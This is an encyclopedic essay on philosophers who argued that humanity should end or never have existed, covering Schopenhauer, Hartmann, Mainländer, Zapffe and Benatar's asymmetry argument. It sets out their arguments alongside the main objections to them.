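# Human thinkers and movements that reasoned toward human extinction

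## What does it mean to reason toward human extinction?

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the human species. Most people who write about it want to prevent it, but since the nineteenth century a small number of philosophers, activists and technologists have argued that humanity should end, should give way to a successor, or should never have existed. Pro-extinctionism is the view that a world without humans would be better than one in which they continue to exist. Some supporters point to the suffering in human life, and others to the damage people do to other species. A more recent group hopes that machines worthier than humans will succeed them.

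To reason toward human extinction is to conclude, from premises about what is good or what people owe to one another, that humanity should cease to exist. Despair or hatred of other people can also lead someone to wish for extinction, without any argument.

The question is recent because two beliefs once made human extinction unthinkable in the West, according to the philosopher Émile Torres in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025). The first was the Great Chain of Being, the idea that nature was a complete series of creatures whose completeness reflected God's perfection, so no kind of creature could disappear. The naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited it in the early 1800s. The second was the Christian belief that the end of the world would lead to eternal life, which weakened among educated people later in the century. The critic Kenneth Tynan proposed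 the word "omnicide", meaning the killing of everyone, only in 1959, as Rubén Mantella notes in *La dictadura del futuro*. Torres calls the study of these questions existential ethics and dates systematic work on the full range of views to about 2015.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Two people might agree that a pandemic that killed everyone would be bad, but for different reasons. One is thinking of the roughly eight billion people who would suffer and die early. The other also counts everyone who would then never live. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another 10 million years, 500 trillion people could live on Earth. Torres describes this difference as one between going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, and being extinct, the state that follows. People make a similar distinction between dying and being dead, and can fear either without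 the other.

David Benatar, a South African philosopher and the best-known academic defender of the view that having children is wrong, also distinguishes two ways of going extinct. In a dying-extinction humanity ends because no one has children, and in a killing-extinction it ends because people are killed. This is close to the difference between a voluntary and a forced ending, but a dying-extinction can also be forced, for example if a government secretly put a sterilising agent into the world's water. Niall Liszt, in Eulogies for Everyone's *Two Ways of Wanting the Future to Be Empty*, uses a case of universal sterilisation to argue that anyone who objects to imposing life on people without their consent must, on the same principle, condemn imposing extinction on them.

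The word "human" is also ambiguous. Most people take it to mean *Homo sapiens*. Some futurists include any successors, even non-biological ones, and some of them add that the successors must have a moral status comparable to ours. On that broader definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish within a century without humanity going extinct. Two people who say they oppose extinction may therefore want opposite futures. Torres uses the narrower meaning and so counts people who would welcome the replacement of the species as pro-extinctionists, a label many of them would reject. Their objection has some merit. Mantella, who is not enthusiastic about grand technological futures, suspects that most Westerners would quite readily give up membership of the species if they could keep the capacity to feel, think, speak and judge.

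### Three views of the last death

Torres sorts opinions about extinction into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionism. Their differences show up on a graph that plots the badness of the situation against the number of deaths in a catastrophe. Nearly everyone, including most people who want humanity to end, accepts that the line rises as more people die. The views differ on what happens to the line when the last person dies.

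Equivalence theorists hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, because once it is complete no one is left to suffer from it. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, nothing bad would have happened. Torres broadly takes this position, which can still count extinction as very bad. A catastrophe that kills everyone has the highest death toll possible, and the last generation might also suffer in ways that the victims of smaller disasters do not. Mantella cites the philosopher Ernest Partridge, who argued that people need to care about something that will outlast them, and that certain knowledge of humanity's end would darken the lives of those who had it. An equivalence theorist can therefore consider even a peaceful, childless ending bad because of how it affects the people who live through it.

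Further-loss theorists believe that a catastrophe becomes much worse when the last person dies. The standard illustration comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Torres suggests that they are thinking of the immediate harm. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of a 99% war could still have descendants, while a 100% war would also prevent everything valuable that might have followed.

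The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had seen the same implication a century earlier. He saw no crime in one person's celibacy, but wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Unlike the war in Parfit's example, this refusal kills nobody, so whatever makes it a crime must lie in humanity's absence afterwards.

Some further-loss theorists do not count lost happiness. Mantella reviews other losses, including the abandoned projects of past generations and the disappearance of the only known creatures capable of morality, which especially troubled the philosopher Hans Jonas. Mantella rejects the impersonal reasoning behind Sidgwick's remark. Mantella and Torres hold that an event can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that nothing can be bad for people who never exist. Philosophers who feel that extinction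 would be the worst outcome have not settled why. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Melinda Roberts (2025) examines an explanation by the philosopher Jeff McMahan and judges it incomplete. She accepts three of its points but finds that a fourth, on which the explanation depends, still needs an argument.

Pro-extinctionists believe that however terrible the catastrophe that causes human extinction, the situation improves once it is over. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, by Andreas Mogensen, quotes Benatar's claim that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people".

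Pro-extinctionists who argue by adding up suffering are closer to Parfit here than they may appear. Being extinct forgoes *G* − *B*, where *G* is all the good that the future would contain if humanity survived and *B* is all the bad. Humanity's absence is therefore a loss, possibly an enormous one, if *G* is larger, and a gain if *B* is larger. Parfit's comparison depends on a forecast of which will be larger, and he was cautious about it. He later wrote that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen replies that "might" falls far short of "will". An equivalence theorist needs no such forecast, since on that view humanity's absence is neither a loss nor a gain.

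Someone can think human extinction would be better without thinking that anyone may bring it about. Most pro-extinctionists accept that killing people is wrong and that killing everyone would be the worst crime possible. They would regard a war that killed everyone as monstrously wrong, even though they think it would leave the world better off. Liszt reports in Eulogies for Everyone that Benatar denies his view gives anyone a licence to kill. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people only to stop having children. Rare exceptions include the Gaia Liberation Front, which called for omnicide on behalf of the biosphere.

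### Pessimism, antinatalism, promortalism, omnicide

Philosophical pessimism is the view that life contains so much unavoidable suffering that non-existence is preferable. Antinatalism is the view that having children is morally wrong, always or nearly always. Promortalism is the view that it is better for those already alive to cease to exist. Omnicide is the killing of everyone, and its advocates think it would be justified. A person can hold each of these views and consistently reject the next, although critics often treat each as leading to the next.

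A pessimist who thinks human life is bad on balance may still conclude that people should keep having children, because she believes only humans could ever relieve the suffering of wild animals. According to Liszt in Eulogies for Everyone, Masahiro Morioka has similarly argued that concern for the suffering of all sentient creatures creates an obligation for humanity to survive.

Antinatalists need not think that anyone would be better off dead. The Finnish bioethicist Matti Häyry once put a test case to Benatar in which the last human alive is dying, and her only companion is a healthy guinea pig with a stretch of normal life ahead of it and then a miserable end. Häyry asked whether she should kill it painlessly while she can. Benatar objected to killing it because a creature already alive has an interest in continuing to live. *Every Conceivable Harm* explains the general point by comparing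 it to marking students' work. An examiner can measure every paper against a perfect score and still set one threshold for a pass and a higher one for a first. Similarly, a life may not be good enough to be worth starting and still be well worth continuing.

A promortalist can believe that everyone would be better off dead and still hold that omnicide is wrong because no one has the right to kill people who want to live. Similarly, a doctor may be certain that a patient would be better off dead and still have no right to kill that patient if the patient wants to live.

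Antinatalism and pro-extinctionism also differ, although humanity would go extinct if everyone followed antinatalism. Liszt explains that antinatalists judge acts, while pro-extinctionists judge states of the world. Someone may think it wrong to create a child who cannot consent to being created and still be sorry at the thought of a planet with no music, or may think an empty planet would be better and still defend every couple's right to have children. *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (Häyry and Sukenick, 2024) defines antinatalism as the view that assigns a negative value to reproduction. This is broader than a claim about wrongdoing and makes antinatalism harder to distinguish from pro-extinctionism. It is also uncomfortable for antinatalists to describe extinction as a mere side effect, because if they want no new people ever to come into existence,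 achieving that aim would mean extinction.

A further premise can close these logical gaps. The most important one is that only reducing suffering matters and that no rights or prohibitions limit how people may do so. A pessimist who accepts it has little basis for objecting to a painless end for everyone. Philosophers have known this since 1958, when R. N. Smart described a "benevolent world-exploder" as an objection to theories of that kind. Liszt considers the objection serious for such theories, but not a threat to an antinatalist whose whole case rests on limits to what people may do to one another.

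### How far the cases count as evidence

We cannot tell from the known cases how often people who think hard about suffering and value arrive at pro-extinctionism. The cases are few, and they are not independent, since later pessimists read earlier ones. Historians and journalists also noticed these people because their conclusions were startling. A philosopher who follows the same argument halfway, finds a premise she cannot accept and returns to other work leaves hardly any trace, and nobody knows how many such people there have been. The scarcity of examples before the nineteenth century is not good evidence that this reasoning rarely ends in pro-extinctionism. If Torres is right that almost nobody in the West at that time thought extinction possible, most earlier thinkers never considered the conclusion and so had no chance to reject it.

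The reasons people give for a belief may not be what caused it. Häyry and Sukenick list explanations people give for their antinatalism, including "We do not have their permission to bring them into existence" and "My life sucks". Someone could sincerely offer the argument from consent but hold the view because they are miserable.

People who reject the conclusion may also be biased. Benatar believes that most people accept his premise about pleasure and pain until they see what it implies, and then "scramble desperately" for a way to avoid the conclusion. He also cites psychological research suggesting that people remember pleasant events disproportionately and rate their own lives too highly. One of his critics, Brooke Alan Trisel, objected that psychologists rely heavily on American undergraduates. Benatar answered with studies of other groups, including children and mill-workers. Even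 if he is right about the bias, it shows only that people's confidence in their own lives is poor evidence, not that their lives are bad. Similarly, a pessimist's unhappiness does not show that the pessimist is mistaken.

The written arguments are better evidence than the biographies because a reader can check which premises an author needed and see where someone who shared most of them stopped. One well-documented case is enough to show that a person can follow a given line of reasoning, such as from compassion to the wish that no one existed. Estimating how many people who start along such a line reach its conclusion requires surveys and experiments with participants who were not chosen for their answers.

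## Why did Schopenhauer and his successors want humanity to end?

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) made the first sustained philosophical case for ending humanity in *The World as Will and Representation* (1819). Few people read the book at first, but in the second half of the century it started a public quarrel about whether life is worth living, which historians call the pessimism controversy. Eduard von Hartmann's *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869) went through ten German editions in about fifteen years. According to *The Varieties of Pessimism*, a survey of the dispute, materialists, theologians, positivists and followers of Kant, who agreed about little else, all tried to refute the pessimists.

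"Pessimism" could mean that history brings no real progress, that this is the worst of all possible worlds, that genuine happiness is impossible, or that non-existence is preferable to existence. The last became the standard meaning. Olga Plümacher, who wrote a history of the dispute and was a pessimist herself, complained that the word wrongly suggested a belief in the worst possible world. Hartmann thought this was the best possible world but still worse than no world at all.

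Schopenhauer, Hartmann and their contemporary Philipp Mainländer all preferred non-existence, but they gave different advice on how to act on that preference because they had different theories about the underlying nature of reality. The Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe, writing in 1933, relied on biology and psychology instead.

### Schopenhauer and the denial of the will

Schopenhauer believed that reality is a single blind striving, which he called the will, and that the world of separate things is only how it appears to a mind. He reasoned that our own body is the one object we know from the inside as well as the outside, and that from the inside we find willing. By analogy, he took everything else to have the same inner nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Schopenhauer* (2003) places him among the first philosophers of his century to argue that the universe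 is not rational at its core.

His route from there to human extinction runs roughly as follows:

1. To will something is to lack it, and to lack it is to suffer.
2. Satisfaction is brief, and either a new desire or boredom follows it.
3. Willing is the essence of every living thing, so better circumstances cannot cure this suffering.
4. The only lasting release is therefore to stop willing.
5. Sexual desire is the will's strongest expression and also produces new sufferers, so a person who gives up willing must begin with complete chastity.

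Schopenhauer accepted that if everyone did this, "the human race would die out," as Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas about extinction, quotes him in The Conversation. He thought human extinction would help animals too. He believed that the world as we know it exists only for a conscious subject, so once human minds had gone, the dimmer minds of animals would vanish as well. Moynihan points out that this argument fails even on Schopenhauer's terms if there are self-conscious beings on other planets.

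Schopenhauer nonetheless rejected suicide, though he did not consider it a sin or a crime. He objected that it rested on mistaken thinking, according to the entry *Arthur Schopenhauer* in Ethics of Suicide, an online archive at the University of Utah. In his view, a person who dies in despair rejects life's sorrows but still wants a better life, so the will is as strong as ever, whereas the ascetic gives up life's pleasures and wants nothing. He made an exception for an ascetic who starves because even the desire for food has gone.

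Schopenhauer had no sympathy for killing others either. The philosopher John Leslie wrote that Schopenhauer's pessimism would encourage a powerful person to pull a lever and end humanity. Ignacio Moya disagrees in *Pessimism and Human Extinction*, on the Blog of the APA. If everything is one will, another creature's pain is in some sense mine, and compassion rules out harming it. Schopenhauer also issued no commands, so extinction could only follow if many people freely decided to renounce desire.

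The metaphysics is the weakest part of the argument, because the way one body feels from the inside is poor evidence about the inner nature of stones and stars. Hartmann added that even on Schopenhauer's theory, there is only one will, so no individual can abolish a private share of it. An ascetic's death leaves the will unchanged, just as a death from a falling roof tile would. And if the body is the will made visible, a person who stopped willing would die at once, so Hartmann concluded that anyone who has to starve to death has not stopped willing.

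### Is pleasure only relief from pain?

Without the metaphysics, Schopenhauer's case depends on his account of desire. He argued that pleasure is negative, meaning that it is only the removal of the pain of an unsatisfied desire. *The Varieties of Pessimism* notes that Kant also thought every enjoyment follows a pain, so the idea was not unique to pessimists. In *Schopenhauer's Pessimism* (2014), David Woods defends the argument that willing necessitates suffering, but treats it as only one of several separate arguments for Schopenhauer's view.

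Hartmann gave the best counterexamples. A delicious taste or a piece of music can please someone who was neither hungry nor longing for music, so there was no earlier pain to relieve. Hartmann thought the desire arises and is satisfied in the same instant. He supported this with the example of a wrong note, which annoys the listener because it arouses the same desire without satisfying it. Schopenhauer had described the enjoyment of art as a delight of the intellect free from all willing, but Hartmann replied that an intellect that wanted nothing could not enjoy anything.

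The claim that every lack hurts is also doubtful. A walker who wants to see the view from the next hill lacks that view but need not be suffering. Wanting something can be pleasant if we expect to get it soon.

Hartmann still thought Schopenhauer was nearly right in practice, because he believed that most pleasures come from relief and that relief is worth much less than the pain before it. Nobody would agree to be stretched on the rack for the pleasure of being released. He therefore gave up the claim that pleasure is never positive and instead tried to show that pain outweighs it.

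### Hartmann's attempt to add up pleasure and pain

Hartmann's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The value of the world is the sum of all pleasure minus all pain, as each creature feels them.
2. Every life contains more pain than pleasure, and the nature of willing makes this unavoidable.
3. Growing intelligence makes matters worse, because it sharpens feeling and destroys comforting illusions.
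4. The world's non-existence would therefore be better than its existence.
5. Suffering comes from the will behind the whole world, so only the end of that will can stop it.

The illusions in the third step are three beliefs about where happiness lies. Hartmann linked each to a period of history and a stage of life.

The first illusion, which Hartmann associated with childhood and the ancient world, is that people can be happy in this life as it is. He examined the supposed sources of happiness one at a time. He argued that health, youth, freedom and a sufficient income only free a person from pain, and that love, ambition and children bring more pain than pleasure. He found a surplus of pleasure only in art and science, which few people can fully enjoy, and those few feel life's other pains more sharply.

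The second illusion, which Hartmann associated with youth and the Middle Ages, is that people will find happiness after death. He rejected it because he thought individual consciousness ended with the body.

The third illusion, which belongs to adulthood and the modern age, is that progress will make future generations happy. Hartmann answered that progress only removes evils, and that people quickly take each improvement for granted. He wrote that people born after the railways arrived felt no happier for having them.

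He also thought that pain counts for more than an equal amount of pleasure. On his view, if *P* is the total pleasure in a life and *Q* the total pain, the life's value is *P* − *kQ*, where *k* is greater than 1. His evidence was that he himself would rather hear nothing than five minutes of discords followed by five minutes of fine music, even if the two seemed equally intense.

This example shows why the sum is so hard. To call a pain and a pleasure equal, Hartmann needs a common scale. If "equal" means that a person would be just willing to accept the pain for the sake of the pleasure, then *k* is 1 by definition. If it means that they feel equally strong, he must explain how to compare the strength of a discord with that of a melody, which he admitted would be very difficult. He still claimed, without measuring any lives, to know the result for every possible life.

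Hartmann did not trust people's verdicts on their own lives. He imagined Death offering a healthy, prosperous man the chance to live the same life again with no memory of the first time, and doubted that the man would accept. Yet he conceded that a woodcutter would choose to repeat his life, and that even a louse would. He thought such answers were mistaken because memory softens past pain, hope brightens the future, vanity makes people pretend to be happy, and the will to live distorts judgement. Thomas Metzinger's "existence bias" is a modern idea similar to the last of these.

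Some of these errors may well be real, but Hartmann corrected for them in only one direction. Low spirits can also distort memory, and a philosopher who has spent years studying life's miseries may overestimate them. Hartmann also said that a creature is exactly as happy as it feels. If so, he needed strong evidence to overrule nearly everyone who says life is good, and his own inspection of human life could not provide it.

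*The Varieties of Pessimism* quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who holds that experience itself has positive value, apart from whether it is pleasant. If he is right, a life could still be worth living even if its pains, correctly added up, somewhat outweighed its pleasures.

### Why human extinction was not enough

Hartmann opposed Schopenhauer's remedy of chastity. If humanity died out that way, he argued, the world would return to its state before the first human, conscious beings would evolve again, and "the whole misery would begin over again". He also condemned individual suicide as selfish, since it relieved one person and left the will untouched. He wanted people to devote themselves to work, family and the advance of civilisation, because he thought only a highly developed humanity could end the will.

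Hartmann thought humanity's job was to end the universe, and Ethics of Suicide reprints the passage in which he gives three conditions for doing so. First, humanity must come to contain more than half of all the active will in the universe. Hartmann thought this possible because he believed a civilised mind holds far more will than an animal or a lump of matter. Second, people must understand that existence is miserable and long for it to stop. Third, communications must be good enough for them to decide together, at the same moment, to end it.

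Hartmann thought that reason cannot cancel a desire directly but can arouse an opposite desire, as when an ambitious man stops wanting praise from people he has learned to despise. In his view, if the will not to exist became as strong as the will to exist, the two would cancel out, and the whole cosmos would vanish because only will kept it in existence. He called these remarks hints rather than a prediction, and allowed that beings on another planet might have to bring about this end if humans failed.

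Moya argues that this ending, like Schopenhauer's, had to be voluntary, and that Hartmann's philosophy rules out exterminating people against their will. Hartmann did not recommend killing, but he required only part of humanity to share the resolve, provided that this part held more than half of the will in the universe. Everyone else, along with every animal, would disappear without having agreed to it.

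Moynihan objects in The Conversation that Hartmann confuses eradicating suffering with eradicating sufferers, when we could instead remove the causes of pain. He cites the philosopher David Pearce, who argues that genetic engineering could eventually phase out suffering and leave people motivated by "gradients of bliss", meaning differences between greater and lesser pleasures. Our descendants might do the same for animals and for other planets, which would be a strong reason for intelligent life to continue.

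Hartmann had considered something like Pearce's programme. He imagined a future in which medicine had conquered disease, chemists made food from inorganic matter and people limited their numbers, and he still thought such a world would offer nothing positive. He saw the difference between ending pain and ending those who feel it, but believed the first was impossible without the second. Among his reasons were that tired nerves dull pleasure and that satisfaction fades while desire persists. These are claims about how nervous systems work, which biologists might one day change. Nobody has yet shown that Pearce's programme can succeed, but Hartmann needed to prove that nothing like it ever could, and he did not.

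### Mainländer's will to death

Philipp Mainländer (1841–1876) shared Schopenhauer's low opinion of life but thought that creatures ultimately strive for death. In *The Philosophy of Redemption* (1876), he argued that before the world there was a single being, God, who wanted not to exist. God could not pass directly into nothing and so broke apart into the many things that make up the universe. Since then, everything has been slowly passing from being to non-being, as things struggle with one another and the total force in the world declines.

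Mainländer's practical conclusion needs two further premises. He held that non-existence is the best thing a person can attain, and that parents live on in their children, so only people who leave no children are completely extinguished at death. He concluded that chastity redeems the individual, and that if everyone practised it, all of humanity would be redeemed. Since he believed in many individual wills, he avoided Hartmann's objection that nobody can deny their own share of one universal will.

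Mainländer expected politics to lead humanity to extinction. According to Gámez's *Aniquilación y extinción*, he thought state-run universal education would help solve poverty and prepare the way for an Ideal State. In that state, humanity would make what he called the "great sacrifice" and die out. He declined to predict whether people would make a common moral decision and carry it out at once or leave the ending to nature.

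Gámez contrasts this with the German writer Ulrich Horstmann, who in the late twentieth century called for weapons of mass destruction to wipe out all life on Earth. Horstmann supposed that the earlier pessimists would have sympathised if they had lived to see the bomb. Gámez replies that Hartmann and Mainländer both thought any redemption required education and growing self-awareness, and that they would have seen a person who set off the weapons as seeking a merely private escape. He says that Mainländer, unlike Horstmann, predicted an end rather than prescribing it. This is fair with regard to killing, but Mainländer did recommend chastity.

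We have no evidence that a God wanted to die. Even if the universe were running down, that would be no reason to hurry it along, just as the certainty of old age is no reason to age faster. The case for chastity as self-redemption also depends on the idea that parents survive in their children. If they don't, death ends parents as completely as it ends childless people. This leaves the more familiar argument that not having children spares them whatever they would have suffered.

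Mainländer killed himself in 1876, at 34, shortly after the first volume of his book appeared. His death is not evidence for or against what he wrote.

### Zapffe and the over-developed mind

Zapffe argued from human self-consciousness rather than from a cosmic will or a sum of pleasures. *The Last Messiah* (Zapffe, 1933) begins with a prehistoric hunter who becomes conscious of himself. When animals come to the waterhole to drink, he feels that they are his brothers in suffering, and he cannot shoot them. His people later find him dead beside the water.

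Zapffe argued that evolution gave humans more consciousness than they can bear. An animal fears the lion in front of it, but humans also foresee their own deaths, imagine the suffering of billions and demand a justice that the universe does not provide. Sarah Dierna writes in *Peter Wessel Zapffe* that self-awareness empties people's metaphysical interest instead of satisfying it. Zapffe compared the human mind to the antlers of the giant deer, which some scientists in his day thought had grown so heavy that they doomed the species.

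Humanity has survived, he argued, because people keep most of this out of their minds. They do so in four main ways:

- **Isolation** means refusing to think or speak about what is disturbing. Adults do not discuss death with children, and some doctors attend only to the technical side of their work.
- **Anchoring** means attaching oneself to something that seems fixed, such as home, God, the state, a career or the future of one's people.
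- **Distraction** means filling the mind with new impressions. Zapffe thought that prison was hard to bear partly because it removes most of them.
- **Sublimation** means turning the pain of life into something valuable, usually art. Zapffe counted his own essay as an example.

The conclusion follows if these defences are both necessary and bound to fail. Zapffe thought they were wearing out, because criticism was destroying inherited beliefs and technology was freeing people from the practical tasks that once occupied their minds. He saw communism and psychoanalysis as new ways of restraining surplus consciousness, but decided that neither could bring lasting peace. At the end of the essay, a last Messiah tells humanity to "be infertile and let the earth be silent after ye", and a mob led by midwives and makers of babies' dummies kills him.

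The giant deer is a poor precedent. In 1974 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould showed that its antlers were about as large as expected for a deer of its size, and argued that males used them for display. But Zapffe used the deer mainly as an illustration, and a more serious problem is that his account of the mind is very hard to test. He could explain despair as the result of seeing the truth and contentment as the result of mental defences. A contented person who has thought hard about death for years would seem to be a counterexample, but Zapffe could always say that some anchoring was still at work.

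He also inferred too quickly from what a belief does for people that it is an illusion. Love for a child may well protect a parent from despair, but that does not make the child's value a fiction or mean that the parent would see more clearly without the love. Zapffe regarded some depression as a message from a deeper sense of life. People in great distress do sometimes notice what others avoid, but they can also miss things, including reasons to expect that the distress will pass.

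### What survives without the metaphysics

*The Varieties of Pessimism* sorts the nineteenth-century arguments by whether they rest on the nature of the world, on the balance of suffering and happiness, or on the impossibility of realising our highest ideals. Only the first kind requires a theory such as Schopenhauer's.

The claim that suffering exceeds happiness then becomes empirical, and might be true of some lives and false of others. A couple who have good reason to expect that their child would suffer terribly and enjoy very little still have a reason not to have that child, regardless of metaphysics. To extend this to every possible child, a pessimist needs either Hartmann's total of happiness and suffering or an argument that does not depend on a total, such as Benatar's later argument from the difference between never existing and existing.

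Zapffe continued the argument from ideals. He thought that people need meaning and justice that the world cannot supply. Whether a life without cosmic justice is worth starting depends on how much people need that justice, and many who have stopped expecting it are still glad to be alive.

Of these thinkers' ideas, the claim that human extinction would end suffering depends most on their metaphysics. Their metaphysics is why Schopenhauer could believe that animals would vanish with us, and Hartmann that a human decision could abolish the stars. If both were wrong, every other suffering creature would remain after humans stopped having children and died out. Hartmann's warning that conscious beings might evolve again doesn't depend on a cosmic will, and anyone who wants to reduce suffering everywhere has to weigh it against the harm that people would do by continuing to exist.

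## Does Benatar show that it would be better if no one were born?

David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) argues against birth without relying on a cosmic will or, in its main argument, on adding up pleasure and pain. The abstract on the University of Cape Town's page for the book gives four conclusions: coming into existence is always a serious harm, having children is always wrong, it is wrong not to abort a foetus in the earlier stages of pregnancy, and it would be better if no new people came into existence and humanity died out as a result.

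Benatar's three arguments concern a difference between pain and pleasure, the poor quality of human life, and the harm that people do to others.

### The asymmetry between pain and pleasure

Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child, X. Benatar compares a world in which X exists with one in which X never does:

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present: bad | Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys this good |
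| **Pleasure** | Present: good | Absent: not bad, because there is nobody to miss it |

He then compares the two cells in each row. Never existing is better with respect to pain. Existing is no better with respect to pleasure, because by "not bad" he means "not worse than having the pleasure". He concludes that existence has a disadvantage and no advantage, so it harms X.

Suppose X's life would contain 100 units of pleasure and a single pinprick that causes 1 unit of pain. Subtracting the pain from the pleasure gives 99, an excellent life. On Benatar's method, the pinprick counts against existence but the pleasure doesn't count in its favor, so X suffers a net harm. This would be true even if the life contained a million units of pleasure. If *P* is the pleasure in a life and *Q* the pain, most people would say that the life is better than never existing by *P* − *Q*, whereas on Benatar's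 method it is worse by *Q*.

The harm of a single pinprick is trivial, and the parents' joy might easily outweigh it. Benatar accepts that the asymmetry does not show how great the harm of existence is and cannot establish antinatalism on its own.

His main reason for believing in the asymmetry is that it explains four judgements that he thinks most people already make:

- We have a duty not to create people who would lead miserable lives, but no duty to create people who would lead happy ones.
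- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, that they created a child who suffers. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a child who never existed, that they failed to create a happy one.
- We are sad about people who suffer in distant places, but not about the happy people missing from uninhabited islands and planets.

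Harman (2009), in *Critical Study*, points out that Benatar's view would also solve a well-known puzzle. A woman has a temporary condition, and any child she conceives now will have a disease that causes some suffering and then death at about forty. If she waits, she will have a different, healthy child. Most people think she should wait, but it is hard to say why, since the first child would have a life worth living and would otherwise never exist. If the good parts of a life do not count in favour of creating it, the disease is enough to explain why she should wait. By the same reasoning, the illnesses in any ordinary life would count against having a child.

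### Objections to the asymmetry

Harman nonetheless rejects the asymmetry, mainly because she thinks absent pain and absent pleasure should be judged by the same standard. Benatar says that absent pain is good relative to the interests of the person who would have felt it, even if that person never exists. By the same standard, absent pleasure seems bad relative to the interests of the person who would have enjoyed it. The fact that nobody misses the pleasure doesn't distinguish the two cases, since nobody feels relieved to avoid the pain either.

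Benatar might instead mean that the absence of pain is impersonally good, making the world better without being better for anyone. Harman replies that the argument would then fail to show that creating a person harms that person. We would also have to weigh all the good in the person's life against the bad, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Benatar relies on the four judgements to break this tie, so his argument would be weaker if something else explained them. Harman suggests that our reasons not to cause suffering are much stronger than our reasons to cause happiness. A couple who decide not to have a miserable child have avoided causing something bad, but it doesn't follow that the child's absence is good. Thaddeus Metz proposes that people may start a life only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this merely restates the judgement about duties and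 doesn't explain our indifference to empty planets.

David Boonin offers a fuller alternative, which treats absent pain and absent pleasure alike but adds that an act is wrong, other things being equal, if it makes things worse for an actual person. Creating a miserable child makes things worse for an actual person, but failing to create a happy child doesn't, because that child never exists. A couple is therefore permitted to have what Boonin calls the Lucky Child, who will experience a million units of pleasure and 100 of pain.

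Benatar objects that Boonin assumes the Lucky Child's life is worth starting. Boonin does assume this, but he doesn't need to prove it. Benatar claims that the asymmetry is the best explanation of the four judgements, so an equally good explanation would undermine Benatar's case. Benatar's better reply is that Boonin's rule concerns only wrongdoing and so cannot explain the judgements about regret or distant planets. A critic could give up some of those judgements. Skott Brill suggests that perhaps we should regret the absence of happy people, and many people who aren't saddened by a lifeless planet still think it fortunate that the Earth has life.

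Metz also argues that even if Benatar is right about all four cells, we need to know how good or bad each one is. If the absent pinprick counts as +1 for never existing and the absent pleasure as 0, X's life is still better, by 99 to 1. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, likewise accepts an asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better.

Benatar does not give the absent pleasure a value of 0, because a present pleasure worth 100 would then be an advantage over it. He compares Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, with Healthy, who never falls ill but lacks the ability to recover quickly. That ability is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. Brill objects that quick recovery is valuable only as a means of escaping illness, while pleasure is valuable in itself.

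Benatar answers that pleasure is good for those who feel it, but that a world is not worse just because it lacks some possible pleasure. He imagines "shmersons", who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, and says it would be bizarre to think the world worse without them. But we can also imagine creatures for whom touching their ears would be agony, and few people would think the world better for not containing them. These examples suggest that the absence of pleasure and the absence of pain are both neutral.

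Benatar may also use "better" inconsistently, a problem Ben Bradley examined in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* (2010). Campbell Brown quotes Benatar's statement that a life containing only good "is neither a harm nor a benefit" compared with never existing. On Benatar's view, a life with one unit of pleasure and no pain is exactly as good as never existing, while a life with 1,000 units of pleasure and one pinprick is worse than never existing. The first life should therefore be better than the second, yet hardly anyone would choose it. Benatar could reply that pleasure counts when we compare two lives but not when we compare a life with never existing, though we could then no longer rank all three options in a single order.

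The four judgements may support the more modest claim that nobody can complain of not having been born, but that claim does not imply that everyone who was born can complain of having been born.

### Do people overrate their lives?

Benatar's second argument doesn't depend on the asymmetry. He claims that human lives are much worse than people think, and that psychological biases hide this from them. These biases include the tendency to remember pleasant events, adaptation, and comparison. He illustrates adaptation in an interview, Farsight's *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, with someone who loses the use of their legs. Their opinion of their life falls at first, then rises back towards its earlier level, although they still cannot walk. People also judge their lives by comparing them with other people's, so they overlook the bad things that all lives have in common.

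Benatar adds that most people think their quality of life is above average, which he calls impossible. But most people can be above average. If nine people score 6 and one scores 1, the average is 5.5 and nine of the ten are above it.

Benatar says people overlook daily hunger, thirst and tiredness, as well as more serious harms such as disease, assault and bereavement. Trisel cited a World Health Organization study in which 22% of primary care patients had suffered persistent pain in the previous year, and stressed that 78% had not. Benatar replied that the share who suffer such pain over a lifetime must be much higher. He also says that there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure, and that most people would refuse an hour of the worst pain imaginable even in return for 23 hours of the most sublime pleasure.

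Harman doubts that the minor discomforts matter much, because being hungry or tired is often neutral and sometimes good. She also argues that some goods, such as loving relationships and rewarding work, may be valuable enough to easily outweigh many discomforts and even make a life with cancer at a young age well worth living. She considers whether some pains might matter as much as these goods, and suggests that knowing one's children are suffering horribly might be one.

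Saul Smilansky objects that people report more happiness in the societies where we would expect them to be happier, which suggests that their reports reflect real differences. Benatar answers that people everywhere could be overestimating their happiness, even if some are happier than others. That is possible, but his conclusion depends on how much people overestimate, and his evidence mainly concerns whether they do. Suppose 0 marks a life no better than nothing. Someone who rates their life at +60 and is 20 units too optimistic still has a life worth +40.

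Benatar judges lives against perfection, in which nobody would fall ill, remain ignorant or die before the age of 100. Our lives fall far short of that, but a test score of 30% also falls far short of perfection and is still above zero. To show that a life is bad overall, Benatar must show that it falls below zero, and comparing it with perfection does not measure that.

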